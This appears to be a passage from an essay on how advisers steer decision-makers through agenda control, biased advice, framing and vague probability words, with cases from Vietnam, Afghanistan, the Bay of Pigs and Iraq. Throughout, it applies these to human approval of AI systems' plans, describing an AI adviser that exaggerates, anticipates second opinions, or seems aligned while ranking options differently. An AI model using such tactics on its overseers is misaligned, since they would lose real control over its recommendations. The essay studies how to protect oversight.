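Romer and Rosenthal conclude that most voters may be better off if the proposer can raise some tax without their approval, because requiring their approval for everything makes refusing very harmful to them. They call this result seemingly perverse. They therefore warned that zero-base budgeting, in which a program must justify its whole budget afresh, could strengthen the agencies it was supposed to restrain. Rules for AI oversight could have the same flaw. If an agency's work stops whenever a human approver rejects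 the system's plan, she will approve some bad plans to keep the work going. She would be in a stronger position if the work could continue under a tolerable default after she refused.

Oregon's school budgets offer some evidence from real votes. Before 1987, a district whose voters rejected its proposal often had little or nothing to fall back on. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" let such a district spend at least as much as in the previous year. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that the safety net sharply limited the proposers' ability to use the threat of a low budget to win approval for a high one. Real politics is more complicated than the model, and Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, concedes that it imposes "enormous, restrictive structure" on the process.

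A good fallback may not be enough to protect a committee. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a proposer who can make new proposals after each vote. If there are enough possible policies, as when a legislature divides up a sum of money, she gets her favorite outcome whatever the original fallback was, even though the voters look ahead. She can appeal to a different majority at each step. A single decider who looks ahead is safer, because they can keep refusing anything that would leave them worse off than they were at the start.

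### Advice that nobody can check

The prosecutor had to report his results truthfully. But much advice is a judgment that the decision-maker can't verify, and then the adviser's bias limits how much he can tell her, even if he wants to help.

Suppose the right number of investigators could be anything from 0 to 100, with every number equally likely. The adviser knows the number and the director doesn't. She wants exactly the right number, but he wants five more, and she knows this. If she believed whatever number he gave, he would add five. If she subtracted five, he would add ten. He therefore can't reliably communicate the exact number, even in code. Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* that when each side responds as well as possible to the other, the adviser in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in.

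With a lean of five, the adviser can report at most three ranges: 0 to 13.3, 13.3 to 46.7, and 46.7 to 100. The director responds to each with its midpoint, 6.7, 30 or 73.3. The adviser has no reason to lie, because a false report would move her too far. If the right number is 10, he wants 15. Saying "low" gets him 6.7, while saying "middle" gets him 30, which is farther from 15. The first boundary falls at 13.3 because there he wants 18.3, which is equally far from 6.7 and 30.

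Each range has to be wider than the one below it by four times the lean. If b is the lean as a fraction of the whole scale, then N ranges will fit only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

For b = 0.05, three ranges give 0.6 and four give 1.2, so the limit is three. With a lean of one point in 100, the limit is seven. At 25 points or more, only one range is left, so the adviser can't tell her anything she will believe.

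The lean hurts both here. The director isn't fooled on average, but she has to act on a vague report, and the adviser would also have been better off if he could have committed himself to telling the truth. This result depends on the adviser adapting to how she reads him. If an AI system always added five and did not react when she discounted its advice, she could subtract five and recover the exact number. But she would have to know the lean, and with a new AI system she probably doesn't.

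### Rival advisers

In theory, the main remedy is a second adviser with different aims. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) considers advisers who can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. A suspicious decider can sometimes manage with only one such adviser. Suppose he wants more investigators and has a file proving the right number. If he won't show it, the decider assumes the number is as low as it could be. An adviser whose file proves 90 will therefore show it, and then so will one whose file proves 80, until only those with the lowest numbers stay silent.

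This works only if she knows that the file exists and which way the adviser leans, and the director with the six-page brief knows neither. A rival adviser can make up for that. If the first adviser shows her only the papers that support 80 investigators when the right number is 50, a second adviser who wants fewer has a reason to show her the rest. In the courtroom, a defense lawyer could order a second test that separated the 30 innocent defendants from the 30 guilty ones, and the judge would convict only the guilty. A rival could also propose a better number than 80 to the director.

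The conditions are demanding. The decider must be able to check the evidence, and for every wrong decision she might make, someone who prefers the right one must have the proof and be able to show it to her. If the right number is 50 and the two advisers want 80 and 90, neither has a reason to correct a figure of 80. Two copies of the same AI system would probably fail in the same way, which also matters for AI debate, where AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. The decider also needs time to read both sides, which she lacks in Aghion and Tirole's model.

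Adding advisers can even make things worse when the decider can't check their advice. In *Decentralized Advice*, Feddersen and Gradwohl compare one adviser who holds all the information with several who each hold a different but related piece. They find that a single decider learns nothing from the several advisers' unverifiable advice, while a group of deciders can learn everything from it.

A director might instead ask her own AI assistant for a second opinion. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, point out that her main adviser can ask the same assistant and see what it will say. Suppose the adviser wants 80 investigators, the assistant says 50, and the director averages the advice she gets. The adviser will recommend 80 if it knows she never consults the assistant, and 110 if it knows she always does, because the average will then be 80. If she consults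 the assistant half the time, the adviser's best recommendation is 86, and she ends up at 68 when she consults it and 86 when she doesn't.

The adviser therefore hits its target exactly if the director never seeks a second opinion or if she always does. With these numbers, it misses by the most when she seeks one about two-thirds of the time. The model assumes that she takes the adviser's recommendation at face value, and a real director might balk at 110. The adviser's target may also be the correct answer, in which case its exaggeration helps her. But a second opinion protects her much less than it appears to if the adviser can predict it.

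### When deferring is good delegation

The most serious objection is that a decider who defers to a better-informed adviser with the same aims is simply delegating well. The models support this objection. In the example based on Aghion and Tirole, a decider with no adviser would do best with an E of about 0.36, for a payoff of about 18. With an adviser who shares her preferences 80% of the time, she gets 73.4, even though his proposals settle most cases. If he always shared them, she could get 90 with no effort of her own.

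In the staffing example, the director's typical error is about 12.6 investigators when the adviser can report only "low," "middle" or "high." If she let him set the number, she would always get five too many, so she would serve her own aims better by giving up the decision than by keeping it and asking for advice. A rule that made her decide for herself would protect her authority but give her a worse result.

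The objection holds, then, when the adviser knows much more than the decider and the gap between their aims is small compared with what she would lose by acting on her own information. To rely on the objection, she needs to know how often the adviser is right about the facts, how closely its aims match hers, and in what kinds of cases their aims differ, but she doesn't need to know the facts of each case. Her authority can then be real, though indirect, if she would have chosen a different adviser had this one been less accurate or had different aims. Her individual approvals would still be ratifications, and it would be more honest to call the arrangement delegation.

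In the models, the approver already knows how closely the adviser's aims match hers, but in practice she has to learn this from experience. With E = 0.1 and e = 0.9, both of them know the facts in only 9 of every 100 cases, and only in those can she compare his favorite with her own. She should see about seven matches if they agree 80% of the time and between five and six if they agree 60% of the time, so she can hardly tell the two rates apart. Checking a case also teaches her about the adviser, a benefit that the payoff formula leaves out. She should therefore check a new adviser more often than the formula implies, and he should not be able to tell which cases she will check.

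An average is also a poor guide to rare cases in which the two want very different things. Aghion and Tirole describe bosses who build a reputation for stepping in only on important matters. They distinguish this from rubber-stamping because such a boss sometimes knows she would prefer another project and still accepts the subordinate's choice. This is a sensible way to delegate as long as she can recognize important matters without relying on the adviser.

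A long record of agreement doesn't prove that an AI adviser shares the decider's aims. In the model in *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026), an AI system may misread the list of options and then recommend its favorite from the list as it understood it. For example, it might pick a paper from a political science journal when asked for an economics paper. All its recommendations could match what the decider wants even though it ranks the options differently. In one example with three options, she can infer from the recommendations only that the system prefers the first to the second. It might rank the third last, as she does, or first, and she would find out only when it began to read the list correctly.

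Kops and Tsakas show that the system's recommendations reveal its full ranking if it treats one list as part of another exactly when it is. Even then, the system might recommend something never on the list. To test their conditions in full, the decider would need to see what the system chose from every possible list, and ten options can form 1,023 lists.

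## Control over questions, categories and options

In the staffing examples, the director and her adviser at least agreed on what an investigator was. But many decisions depend on a number that someone first has to define. In 1967, American officials tried to tell whether they were winning the war in Vietnam by estimating how many enemies were left in the South. Estimates ran from under 300,000 to 600,000, and much of the gap arose because officials disagreed about which people to count.

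### Who counted as an enemy

General William Westmoreland, the US commander in Vietnam, was trying to wear the enemy down, and in mid-1967 his staff predicted that Communist losses would soon exceed replacements. If the strategy worked, the total in the order of battle, the official count of enemy forces, would fall. Harold Ford, who worked on Vietnam at the CIA in the 1960s, recounts the history of that count in the agency history *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*.

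The tally included regular troops, their support units, guerrillas and political organizers. It also included part-time village militia, whom Westmoreland's command had hardly studied. For more than a year and a half, the command reported the same combined figure for guerrillas and militia, 112,760. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, went through captured documents in 1966 and concluded by December that the enemy had 600,000 people in all, about twice the official figure. His colleagues generally thought he was surer than the evidence allowed, according to the CIA's *Background Statement on Samuel A. Adams* (1975), but they agreed that the official count was much too low. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara also distrusted the command's reports of progress, and in April 1967 he took the unusual step of asking the CIA, a civilian agency, for its own regular count. In May the agency told the State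 Department that the total was probably around 500,000.

Richard Helms, the CIA's director, wanted his agency and the military to agree on one set of figures for Special National Intelligence Estimate 14.3-67. When the drafters in Washington deadlocked, he sent a team led by his Vietnam assistant, George Carver, to Saigon in September. Carver cabled back that the command's officers seemed to be under orders to keep the total below 300,000. After three days of argument, he accepted a compromise that gave no number for the militia. Adams later said that a cable from Helms had forced the deal. The CIA denied that the cable existed, and Ford found the testimony contradictory. Helms recalled thinking that it "didn't mean a damn" which figures the two sides agreed on.

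The CIA statement gives the numbers at each stage:

| Category | Washington draft, August | Military command | Saigon agreement | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular troops | 121,000 | 119,000 | 119,000 | 118,000 |
| Support troops | 40,000–60,000 | 29,000 | 35,000–40,000 | 35,000–40,000 |
| Guerrillas | 60,000–100,000 | 65,000 | 70,000–90,000 | 70,000–90,000 |
| Political organizers | 90,000 | 85,000 | 75,000–85,000 | 75,000–85,000 |
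| Militia and similar groups | 120,000 | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Sum | 431,000–491,000 | 298,000 | 299,000–334,000 | 298,000–333,000 |

The low end of the total fell by 133,000 between the August draft and the published estimate, and 120,000 of that came from dropping the militia. The two sides argued about evidence for the number of guerrillas, and the command raised its figure. A more convincing captured document might have changed that figure again, but it could not have restored the militia to the total, which excluded them by definition.

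### The case for each count

The command had respectable reasons for leaving the militia out. In the estimate, the CIA (1967) described the self-defense forces, the largest militia group, as largely unarmed people of all ages, many of them women, who stayed in their home areas. Adding them to trained infantry gives a total that means very little. The command also counted enemy units only on hard evidence, such as prisoners or several documents from a unit's headquarters, and it had little such evidence for hamlet militia. Westmoreland later argued that including new, higher militia figures would have shown a sudden increase in enemy strength, when "those people were essentially non-combatants and had been there all along." The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour replayed this defense in 1985. For a general who wants to know how many troops could attack a city next month, Westmoreland's total is probably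 more useful than Adams's.

The CIA's analysts agreed that the militia were not an attacking force, but they thought the United States was fighting the whole organization. Militia members built bunkers, warned of approaching troops and inflicted casualties when American soldiers entered their villages. Adams later testified that irregular forces had caused a third of American casualties, and George Allen, another CIA analyst, attributed as many as 40% to the self-defense forces. Both men had long wanted to count the militia, which is a reason for some caution about their figures.

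Adams had a better argument about the quality of the evidence. Four days before publication, in *Comments on the Current Drafts of the Introductory Note and Text*, he noted that a September draft by the command's own intelligence staff had put the self-defense forces at about 100,000 and a clandestine branch at 20,000. He thought these numbers were probably as good as others in the estimate, which gave ranges for groups that nobody could count well.

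The command's officers also had a political reason to exclude the militia. General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's deputy, warned in August that including it would bring the total to 420,000–431,000. The command had been giving the press a figure of about 299,000, and he expected reporters to draw "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion." Robert Komer, who ran the pacification program, told Carver that a total above 400,000 would be politically unacceptable. This does not refute the military argument, since a definition can be both defensible and convenient. An adviser can therefore argue honestly for the definition he prefers without ever mentioning why he prefers it. The analysts in the coin-flip trial had a similar freedom when they chose what to measure.

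The definition did have one serious flaw. The estimate excluded the militia from enemy strength, but the CIA text concedes that some militia members "account for a part of the total Communist military losses." In *The 'Order of Battle' Problem* (1968), Carver complained that the command was subtracting all reported enemy deaths from the forces it counted. Suppose that a counted force of 240,000 loses 40,000 people in a year and replaces them all, while the uncounted militia lose 20,000. If the command subtracts all 60,000 deaths from the counted force, its records will show 220,000. The enemy will appear to be shrinking toward defeat, although the counted force still has 240,000 people.

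### What officials read, and what investigators found

In the conclusions at the start of the estimate, the CIA gave 118,000 regular troops and 70,000–90,000 guerrillas, and reported that enemy strength had declined over the past year. Those figures add up to 208,000 at most. The total in paragraph 37, which includes support troops, is 223,000–248,000, and the CIA adds there that the whole Communist organization is "considerably greater." Even Ford, who had studied the full text, reports the total as 208,000, as does War on the Rocks' *Cooking the Books on the Islamic State and the Viet Cong*. A busy official probably took away the same number. If he remembered the total of 260,000–280,000 in the previous year's estimate, *NIE 14.3-66*, he would have seen a steep fall, although the CIA did explain in the new text that its categories had changed.

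Eleven weeks later, in the Tet Offensive, Communist forces attacked 39 of South Vietnam's 44 provincial capitals. The offensive discredited the official optimism, but it did not settle the argument about militia. A later CIA study concluded that there had probably been over 160,000 regular Communist troops in the country. The command had counted 115,016, so it had also undercounted soldiers whom everyone agreed to include. Carver thought the enemy's failure to follow up the attacks showed that the agreed figures had been roughly right. Washington had little warning despite the CIA's higher count, because analysts at headquarters had dismissed their Saigon colleagues' forecast of a major offensive.

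Adams filed a formal complaint in 1968, but the CIA's inspector general and a review board both rejected his charges about the agency's conduct. The agency said in its 1975 statement that it had sent its higher figures to senior officials many times, which makes it hard to say that it suppressed them. A House committee held hearings that year. In 1982 a CBS documentary based largely on Adams's work accused Westmoreland of deliberately understating enemy strength, and Westmoreland sued for $120 million.

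Two of Westmoreland's former intelligence officers testified against him. General Joseph McChristian said that Westmoreland had refused to send Washington a cable with higher figures because it would be a "political bombshell." Colonel Gains Hawkins, who had run the count, admitted ordering his staff to cut numbers without evidence. Westmoreland testified that he had briefed his superiors on the higher figures in May 1967. He dropped the case in February 1985, shortly before it would have gone to the jury. CBS paid him nothing and stood by the broadcast, but joined him in a statement that it did not consider him unpatriotic or disloyal. Most of the jurors interviewed for *Some Tell Admiration for General*, a Los Angeles Times report, had been leaning toward CBS, though several were still unsure what the truth was.

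The evidence that the command kept to a ceiling for political reasons is strong, because it includes cables from 1967 and testimony by officers who enforced the ceiling. Nobody proved that Westmoreland deceived the president. Lyndon Johnson knew at least something of the dispute, since his national security adviser, Walt Rostow, warned him that the press might seize on the earlier underestimate. People who had never heard the argument behind the published total were the most likely to take it at face value.

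### The option in the middle

Even if a decision-maker accepts every number in a brief, someone else may have chosen her options. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, described a standard way bureaucracies do this in his memoir *White House Years* (1979). Officials present only one real option and place it in the middle, where it is easy to identify. Kissinger's joking example was a choice between "nuclear war, present policy, or surrender."

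Placing the preferred option between two extremes works without a false statement. As in the hotline brief, the extremes make the middle option look moderate, and the decider can spend the meeting rejecting them and feel that she has exercised judgment. The record will show that she considered three alternatives. In the school-budget model, the proposer's power depended on a poor fallback that already existed, but officials who write a list of options can invent poor alternatives.

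An adviser could shift a close decision by adding a more extreme option that he expects few people to want, even if that option isn't absurd. In *Choice in Context* (1992), Simonson and Tversky asked people to choose between a cheap camera and a better one, and the two were equally popular. When the researchers added a third, much more expensive camera, 57% chose the one that was now in the middle and 22% chose the cheapest.

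Nixon tried to protect himself from this kind of control. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Kissinger in the White House*, he dreaded receiving a single recommendation, often a compromise between agencies, that he could only accept or reject. The White House therefore asked each agency for its own recommendation, and Kissinger and his staff screened them before they reached the president. This gave Nixon more options, but it also shifted much of the control over which options he saw from the agencies to Kissinger.

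### Afghanistan, 2009

In the autumn of 2009, President Obama was deciding how many more troops to send to Afghanistan. Woodward (2010), in *Military thwarted president seeking choice in Afghanistan*, reports that Obama had spent two months asking for a range of options, including some that would limit American involvement and provide a way out. His top three military advisers kept pressing for 40,000 more troops. At the eighth review session, on November 11, he protested, "You have given me one option."

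On paper, Obama had four options, ranging from about 20,000 troops to 85,000. By Woodward's account, the officers conceded that two of them weren't feasible, and the other two were variations on the 40,000-troop option. A reviewer of Woodward's book *Obama's Wars* in Strategic Studies Quarterly similarly concluded that the president could only approve one of two military plans, which differed mainly in the number of troops. With these options, the question became how many soldiers to send instead of what the United States should try to achieve.

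Woodward relied on interviews with officials who had a stake in how the story came out. The military's position was also defensible, since officers who sincerely believe that a smaller force will fail have no duty to pretend otherwise. Good Morning America quoted a defender of the review who said that any option would have caused some debate, and that the participants had discussed at length the need to avoid an open-ended commitment. But Obama had asked what a limited commitment would look like, and an adviser can describe one and then explain why he advises against it.

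Obama eventually wrote his own option. He approved 30,000 troops, set July 2011 as the date when they would begin to leave, and dictated the conditions in a six-page "terms sheet" that resembled a contract with his generals. A critic in Small Wars Journal called it a stew of compromises and pointed out that the president could no longer blame his staff if it failed. This is a drawback of drafting an option at the top, where fewer people are free to criticize it. Still, the withdrawal date reflected his own aim, which the military's plans had not met, so this part of the decision was more than a ratification. He showed less independence on the troop number, which was close to what his advisers had wanted all along.

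### Lives saved and lives lost

The wording of an outcome can change a decision even when the options and numbers stay the same. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programs to fight a hypothetical disease expected to kill 600 people. One program would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the people who read this version, 72% chose the sure program.

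A second group read that 400 people would die under the first program, while under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. These are the same programs, but now only 22% chose the sure one. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which the wording sets. People tend to avoid risk when they are thinking about gains, such as lives saved, and to accept it when thinking about losses.

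The effect is real but probably smaller than originally reported. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the problem with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found an effect in the same direction but about half as large, equivalent to a gap of a little under 30 percentage points instead of 50. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of 136 papers on framing found a small to moderate average effect that varied a good deal with the design of the experiment.

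Researchers also dispute what the effect means. Mandel, in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014), argued that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200," because the sentence leaves out the other 400. On that reading, the sure program is better in the first version than in the second. When he specified that exactly 200 would be saved or exactly 400 would die, the effect disappeared. Some of the original participants may therefore have drawn a sensible conclusion from an incomplete sentence. An adviser can still sway a decider this way, because briefs often contain incomplete sentences and the adviser chooses what they leave out.

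The problem is also designed to be a close call, since both programs save 200 people on average. Wording would presumably matter less if one program saved 200 for certain and the other offered a one-in-ten chance of saving all 600. But a biased adviser could still use wording to change the outcome of close calls without producing an obvious mistake.

### Questions that expose the frame

In March 1968, at a meeting of Johnson's outside advisers, a general described Tet as a crushing defeat for the enemy. Arthur Goldberg, a former Supreme Court justice, compared the enemy casualties the command claimed with the enemy strength it had reported and saw that hardly anyone could be left. "Who, then, are we fighting?" he asked, according to Ford. Because both figures came from the command, he could question its account without expertise in guerrilla warfare.

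An official reading the estimate four months earlier could have asked which groups the old total had included and the new one left out, whether their deaths still counted as enemy losses, and what the total was under each definition. McNamara had already taken a useful step by going to a second adviser, but Helms then wanted the two advisers to agree. An official who wants to know how much a total depends on a definition should ask for both counts and forbid the advisers to reconcile them first.

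A decider who is given a list of options can ask the adviser what facts would lead him to recommend each one. If the adviser can't think of any for an option, it isn't a real alternative. Obama could also have set a troop limit and asked for the best plan within it, for example with 10,000 more troops or with none. But he had been asking for alternatives for two months, so a better question might not have been enough. He might have done better to have someone who believed in the smaller plan draft it, and then let the generals criticize the draft.

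In the disease problem, the decider only needs to ask what happens to the other 400 people if 200 live. She can answer this question herself by writing down how many people live and how many die under each program before she chooses.

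## Control over evidence and the wording of doubt

The disease problem gave people exact odds, but officials often have to work from a phrase. In March 1951, American intelligence agencies warned in an estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility." A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent what odds the drafters had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, which startled the chairman because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent recalls in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence with him what odds they had meant. One had meant 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest fell in between.

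If preparing for an attack costs a third as much as being caught unprepared, preparing is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above one in three. The two colleagues had agreed to the same words, but a planner who knew what the first meant by them would do nothing, while one who knew what the second meant would start preparing at once. No attack came in 1951, and the phrase was too vague for anyone to say whether the estimate had been wrong.

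Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the same board, drew up a table to prevent this. "Almost certain" would mean about 93%, "probable" about 75% and "probably not" about 30%, each with a margin on either side. They reserved "possible" for important matters whose odds nobody could estimate, and they banned putting adjectives such as "serious" in front of it. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets," thought the table gave language a bogus precision. Their best argument was that many readers are poets too and won't notice the precision. Kent agreed but deplored it. He also suspected that writers liked vague phrases because nobody could hold them responsible for what they had written.

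Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey from about the same time in which 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officials translated common phrases into percentages. For "probably," 90% of the analysts and 86% of the officials were within ten points of their group's most common answer. For "serious possibility," only about half of each group came that close, and answers commonly ranged from 25% to 95%.

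### A fair chance

In early 1961, the CIA was planning to land a force of Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro, and President Kennedy wanted a military opinion. On February 3, the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara an evaluation in which they gave the plan "a fair chance of ultimate success." Fifteen years later, the officer who wrote it, General David Gray, told the historian Peter Wyden that the Chiefs had put the odds at roughly three in ten. Gray was still troubled that he had not insisted on figures.

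*War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) describes how differently people read the phrase. Gray had meant it as a warning, like a grade of C, and McNamara recalled taking it that way. The commandant of the Marine Corps, David Shoup, thought the plan should have worked. Supporters of the invasion quoted the phrase in their briefing papers. Kennedy came to believe that the Chiefs had endorsed the plan, and after it failed he wondered why nobody had warned him.

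The Chiefs had included several warnings. They called the arrangements for supplying the force "marginal at best," and they wrote that without a popular uprising or substantial reinforcements the Cuban army could eventually destroy the beachhead. But they also wrote that the air operations, the parachute drop and the landing "should be successful," in some cases under conditions such as surprise. If each of these three had an 80% chance of success, an uprising had a 60% chance, and the chances were independent, the whole plan would have had a chance of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 31%, close to Gray's figure. A reader who saw that each step was likely to succeed might never multiply the chances together.

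The story has two weaknesses. The Chiefs were evaluating an earlier plan to land near the city of Trinidad, before the planners moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs. The recollections also all date from after the failure, when people had reason to remember having doubts. But according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, McNamara told investigators within weeks of the failure that the Chiefs had thought the revised plan's chances were marginal too, and had still wanted to try it.

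Kennedy was therefore partly right to think that the Chiefs supported the invasion. They may have thought a three-in-ten chance was worth taking, but that judgment was the president's to make. He needed the odds to make it, and "fair chance" was closer to a recommendation.

### The aluminum tubes

In the autumn of 2002, the United States was deciding whether to invade Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, American analysts had been shocked to learn how much of Iraq's nuclear weapons program they had missed, and UN inspections had ended in 1998. In a National Intelligence Estimate completed on October 1, most agencies judged that Iraq had restarted the program and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. They also judged that Iraq had biological weapons and had probably stocked 100 to 500 metric tons of chemical agents. After the invasion of March 2003, investigators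 established that these judgments were wrong.

The presidential commission on weapons of mass destruction (WMD) reported on the failure in 2005. Its *Case Study* traces the nuclear judgment largely to a shipment of aluminum tubes. As late as December 2000, analysts had seen no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program. A few months later they learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength tubes, and CIA analysts concluded that these were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Nuclear experts at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely meant for artillery rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed, but the Army's conventional weapons specialists sided with the CIA because they thought the tubes were a poor choice for rockets.

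Everyone agreed that Iraq could use the tubes in a centrifuge. The CIA told senior officials about the dispute and also pointed out this consensus, but the consensus was little evidence of what Iraq wanted the tubes for. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

As an invented example, suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 40% chance that Iraq has restarted its nuclear program. She would expect Iraq to buy such tubes with a probability of 60% if it has, and 50% even if it hasn't, because it also builds rockets. The purchase should then raise her estimate only to 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.30), or 44%. If she forgets the rockets and thinks Iraq would have only a 5% chance of buying the tubes without a nuclear program, her estimate will rise to 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.03), or 89%. Everything she writes about the tubes and centrifuges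 could be accurate in both cases.

The way the agencies counted opinions had a similar effect. According to the estimate, "most agencies" found the tubes compelling evidence of a nuclear program. Four agencies held this view and two disagreed, but two of the four mainly collected intelligence, one from intercepted communications and the other from satellite images. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) explains that the agencies that analyzed evidence from all types of sources were split two to two. In an earlier paper, the CIA had reported that "some" in the intelligence agencies thought the tubes were more likely meant for conventional weapons, and then cited the Army's "national experts" against them. That sentence did not identify the "some" as the Energy Department's experts, who were the government's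 main experts on nuclear matters.

Only the State Department's bureau disputed the broader conclusion that Iraq had restarted its program. The others agreed for different reasons. The CIA relied mainly on the tubes. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but was persuaded by other purchases, the regrouping of nuclear scientists, activity at suspect sites and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. None of the other agencies gave much weight to the uranium reports, which turned out to rest on forged documents. An official who asked each agency for its reasons would have had much less confidence in the majority than one who only counted the agencies.

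Iraq's explanation that the tubes were for rockets did not persuade CIA analysts, who thought it was probably a cover story. Two months before the invasion, writing about a separate dispute over Iraq's ties to al-Qaeda, Davis recalled former CIA director William Casey's rule that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." The rule is sound when nobody has looked, but finding nothing in the places where evidence should be ought to lower the odds that the claim is true, at least a little. International inspectors returned to Iraq late in 2002 and concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets, but the CIA did not change its view.

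### One source, many reports

"Curveball" was the code name of an Iraqi refugee in Germany who described mobile factories for biological weapons. Nearly all the American intelligence on these factories came from him, and he had made it up. The WMD Commission blamed Defense Department collectors for passing on his reports without checking whether he was reliable, and CIA analysts for trusting reports that fitted what they already believed.

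By early 2003, some intelligence officials seriously doubted Curveball. Secretary of State Colin Powell was then preparing to present the case against Iraq to the UN Security Council and was trying to remove questionable material from his speech. He depended on his advisers to know which evidence was weak, and nobody told him about the doubts.

The president received a short intelligence briefing each morning, and the Commission found that a steady run of items on one topic looked like confirmation even when they all came from the same source. Suppose an official thinks the factories are as likely to exist as not, and that a report of them is three times as likely if they do. Five reports from independent sources should raise the odds that they exist to 243 to 1 (3⁵). Five reports from one man who would repeat his story whether or not they exist should raise the odds only to 3 to 1. The official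 needs to know how many sources there are to distinguish these cases, and she can't learn that from a headline.

### Doubts lost on the way to the public

On October 4, three days after the agencies completed the classified estimate, the head of US intelligence published a white paper on Iraq's weapons. The following week, Congress authorized the president to use force. The Senate Intelligence Committee later compared the two documents:

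| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons program | "We judge" that all its key parts are active | All its key parts are active |
| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information," but probably 100 to 500 metric tons | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Aluminum tubes | The Energy Department thinks they are probably not for the nuclear program | "Some" specialists think they are probably for conventional weapons |
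| Drones | Probably for biological weapons, but Air Force intelligence disagrees | "Most analysts" think one type is probably for biological weapons |
| Attacks on the United States | Iraq would try them if it feared for the regime's survival, or possibly for revenge | Iraq can deliver biological agents, "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |

The official in charge of the white paper, the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia, told the committee's staff that he had removed "we" for reasons of style. He didn't know whether the paper would name an author, and without one, readers would not know who "we" were. He also thought that the heading "key judgments" made it clear that everything below it was a judgment. The drafters did not name the agencies that disagreed because they thought Iraq could use the rocket explanation to hide a nuclear program if it learned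 that some American experts believed that explanation.

These are respectable reasons, but the drafters could have kept the doubts when they edited the text. In a 1998 white paper on the same subject, the agencies almost entirely avoided "we" by writing "probably," "apparently" and "the evidence strongly suggests." The 2002 drafters did keep "probably" in several places and even added it in one, about which chemical agents Iraq was making.

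Wark's survey gives a rough idea of how much the missing words could matter. His analysts most often took "we believe" to mean 70%, while nearly all of them took a plain "are" to mean 90–100%. Kent expected "we judge" to acquire the same meaning as "we believe." If it did, deleting "we judge" could raise a reader's estimate by as much as 30 percentage points. The survey was almost forty years old by then, though, and many readers probably thought "we judge" was just how officials write. Still, an AI system asked to tidy up a brief could easily make the same change without favoring any side.

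### Why they were wrong

PBS's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004) reported the Senate committee's conclusion that the estimate's judgments went beyond the underlying reports or lacked support in them. The WMD Commission thought analysts had started from a reasonable hypothesis, given Saddam's record of using chemical weapons and deceiving inspectors. But the hypothesis became a presumption, until analysts in effect required evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons. The commission thought they should have been franker about how little they knew, though it did not expect them to have discovered the truth.

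Neither inquiry found an analyst who had changed a judgment under political pressure. The Senate committee's staff interviewed more than 200 people and followed up specific allegations. For example, a former Pentagon desk officer said that a military analyst had been pressured to alter a briefing on Iraq, but the analyst told the staff that nobody had asked him to. At a discussion described in the Wilson Center's *The WMD Commission Report*, Commission member Walter Slocombe pointed out that the agencies had resisted pressure to link Iraq to al-Qaeda. He also said that both the government and the agencies had a mindset that was closed to other views of the weapons.

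These findings have limits. An analyst may not know that she has slanted a judgment, as Kent had feared. The Commission also wrote, in a passage that Media Matters (2006) quoted, that it had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence, and the Senate committee left officials' public statements for a later phase. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that the Commission had treated plain signs of politics as bad management. One example it gave was the removal of an analyst who pressed for a reassessment of Iraq's chemical weapons, but he was working in Iraq, so his removal presumably came after the invasion and can't explain the October 2002 estimate. Carnegie's earlier article, *Intelligence Failures* (2004), was more cautious. It treated the sudden shift in that estimate as a sign of undue influence, though not as proof.

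Paul Pillar, the intelligence officer responsible for the white paper, makes a different argument. In a 2006 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, he wrote that the administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made. Its policymakers did not ask him for a broad assessment of Iraq until a year into the war, but they repeatedly asked about links to al-Qaeda. The dates in the Senate report fit this account. By May 2002, senior White House and cabinet-department officials had asked for a public paper on Iraq's weapons. Senators, not the administration, asked for the classified estimate, in September. Pillar later said he regretted his part in the white paper. In *Fixing the Facts* (2011), the political scientist Joshua Rovner argues more generally that leaders who have publicly committed to a disputed policy want intelligence agencies to support it in public, because voters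 trust the agencies' apparent independence.

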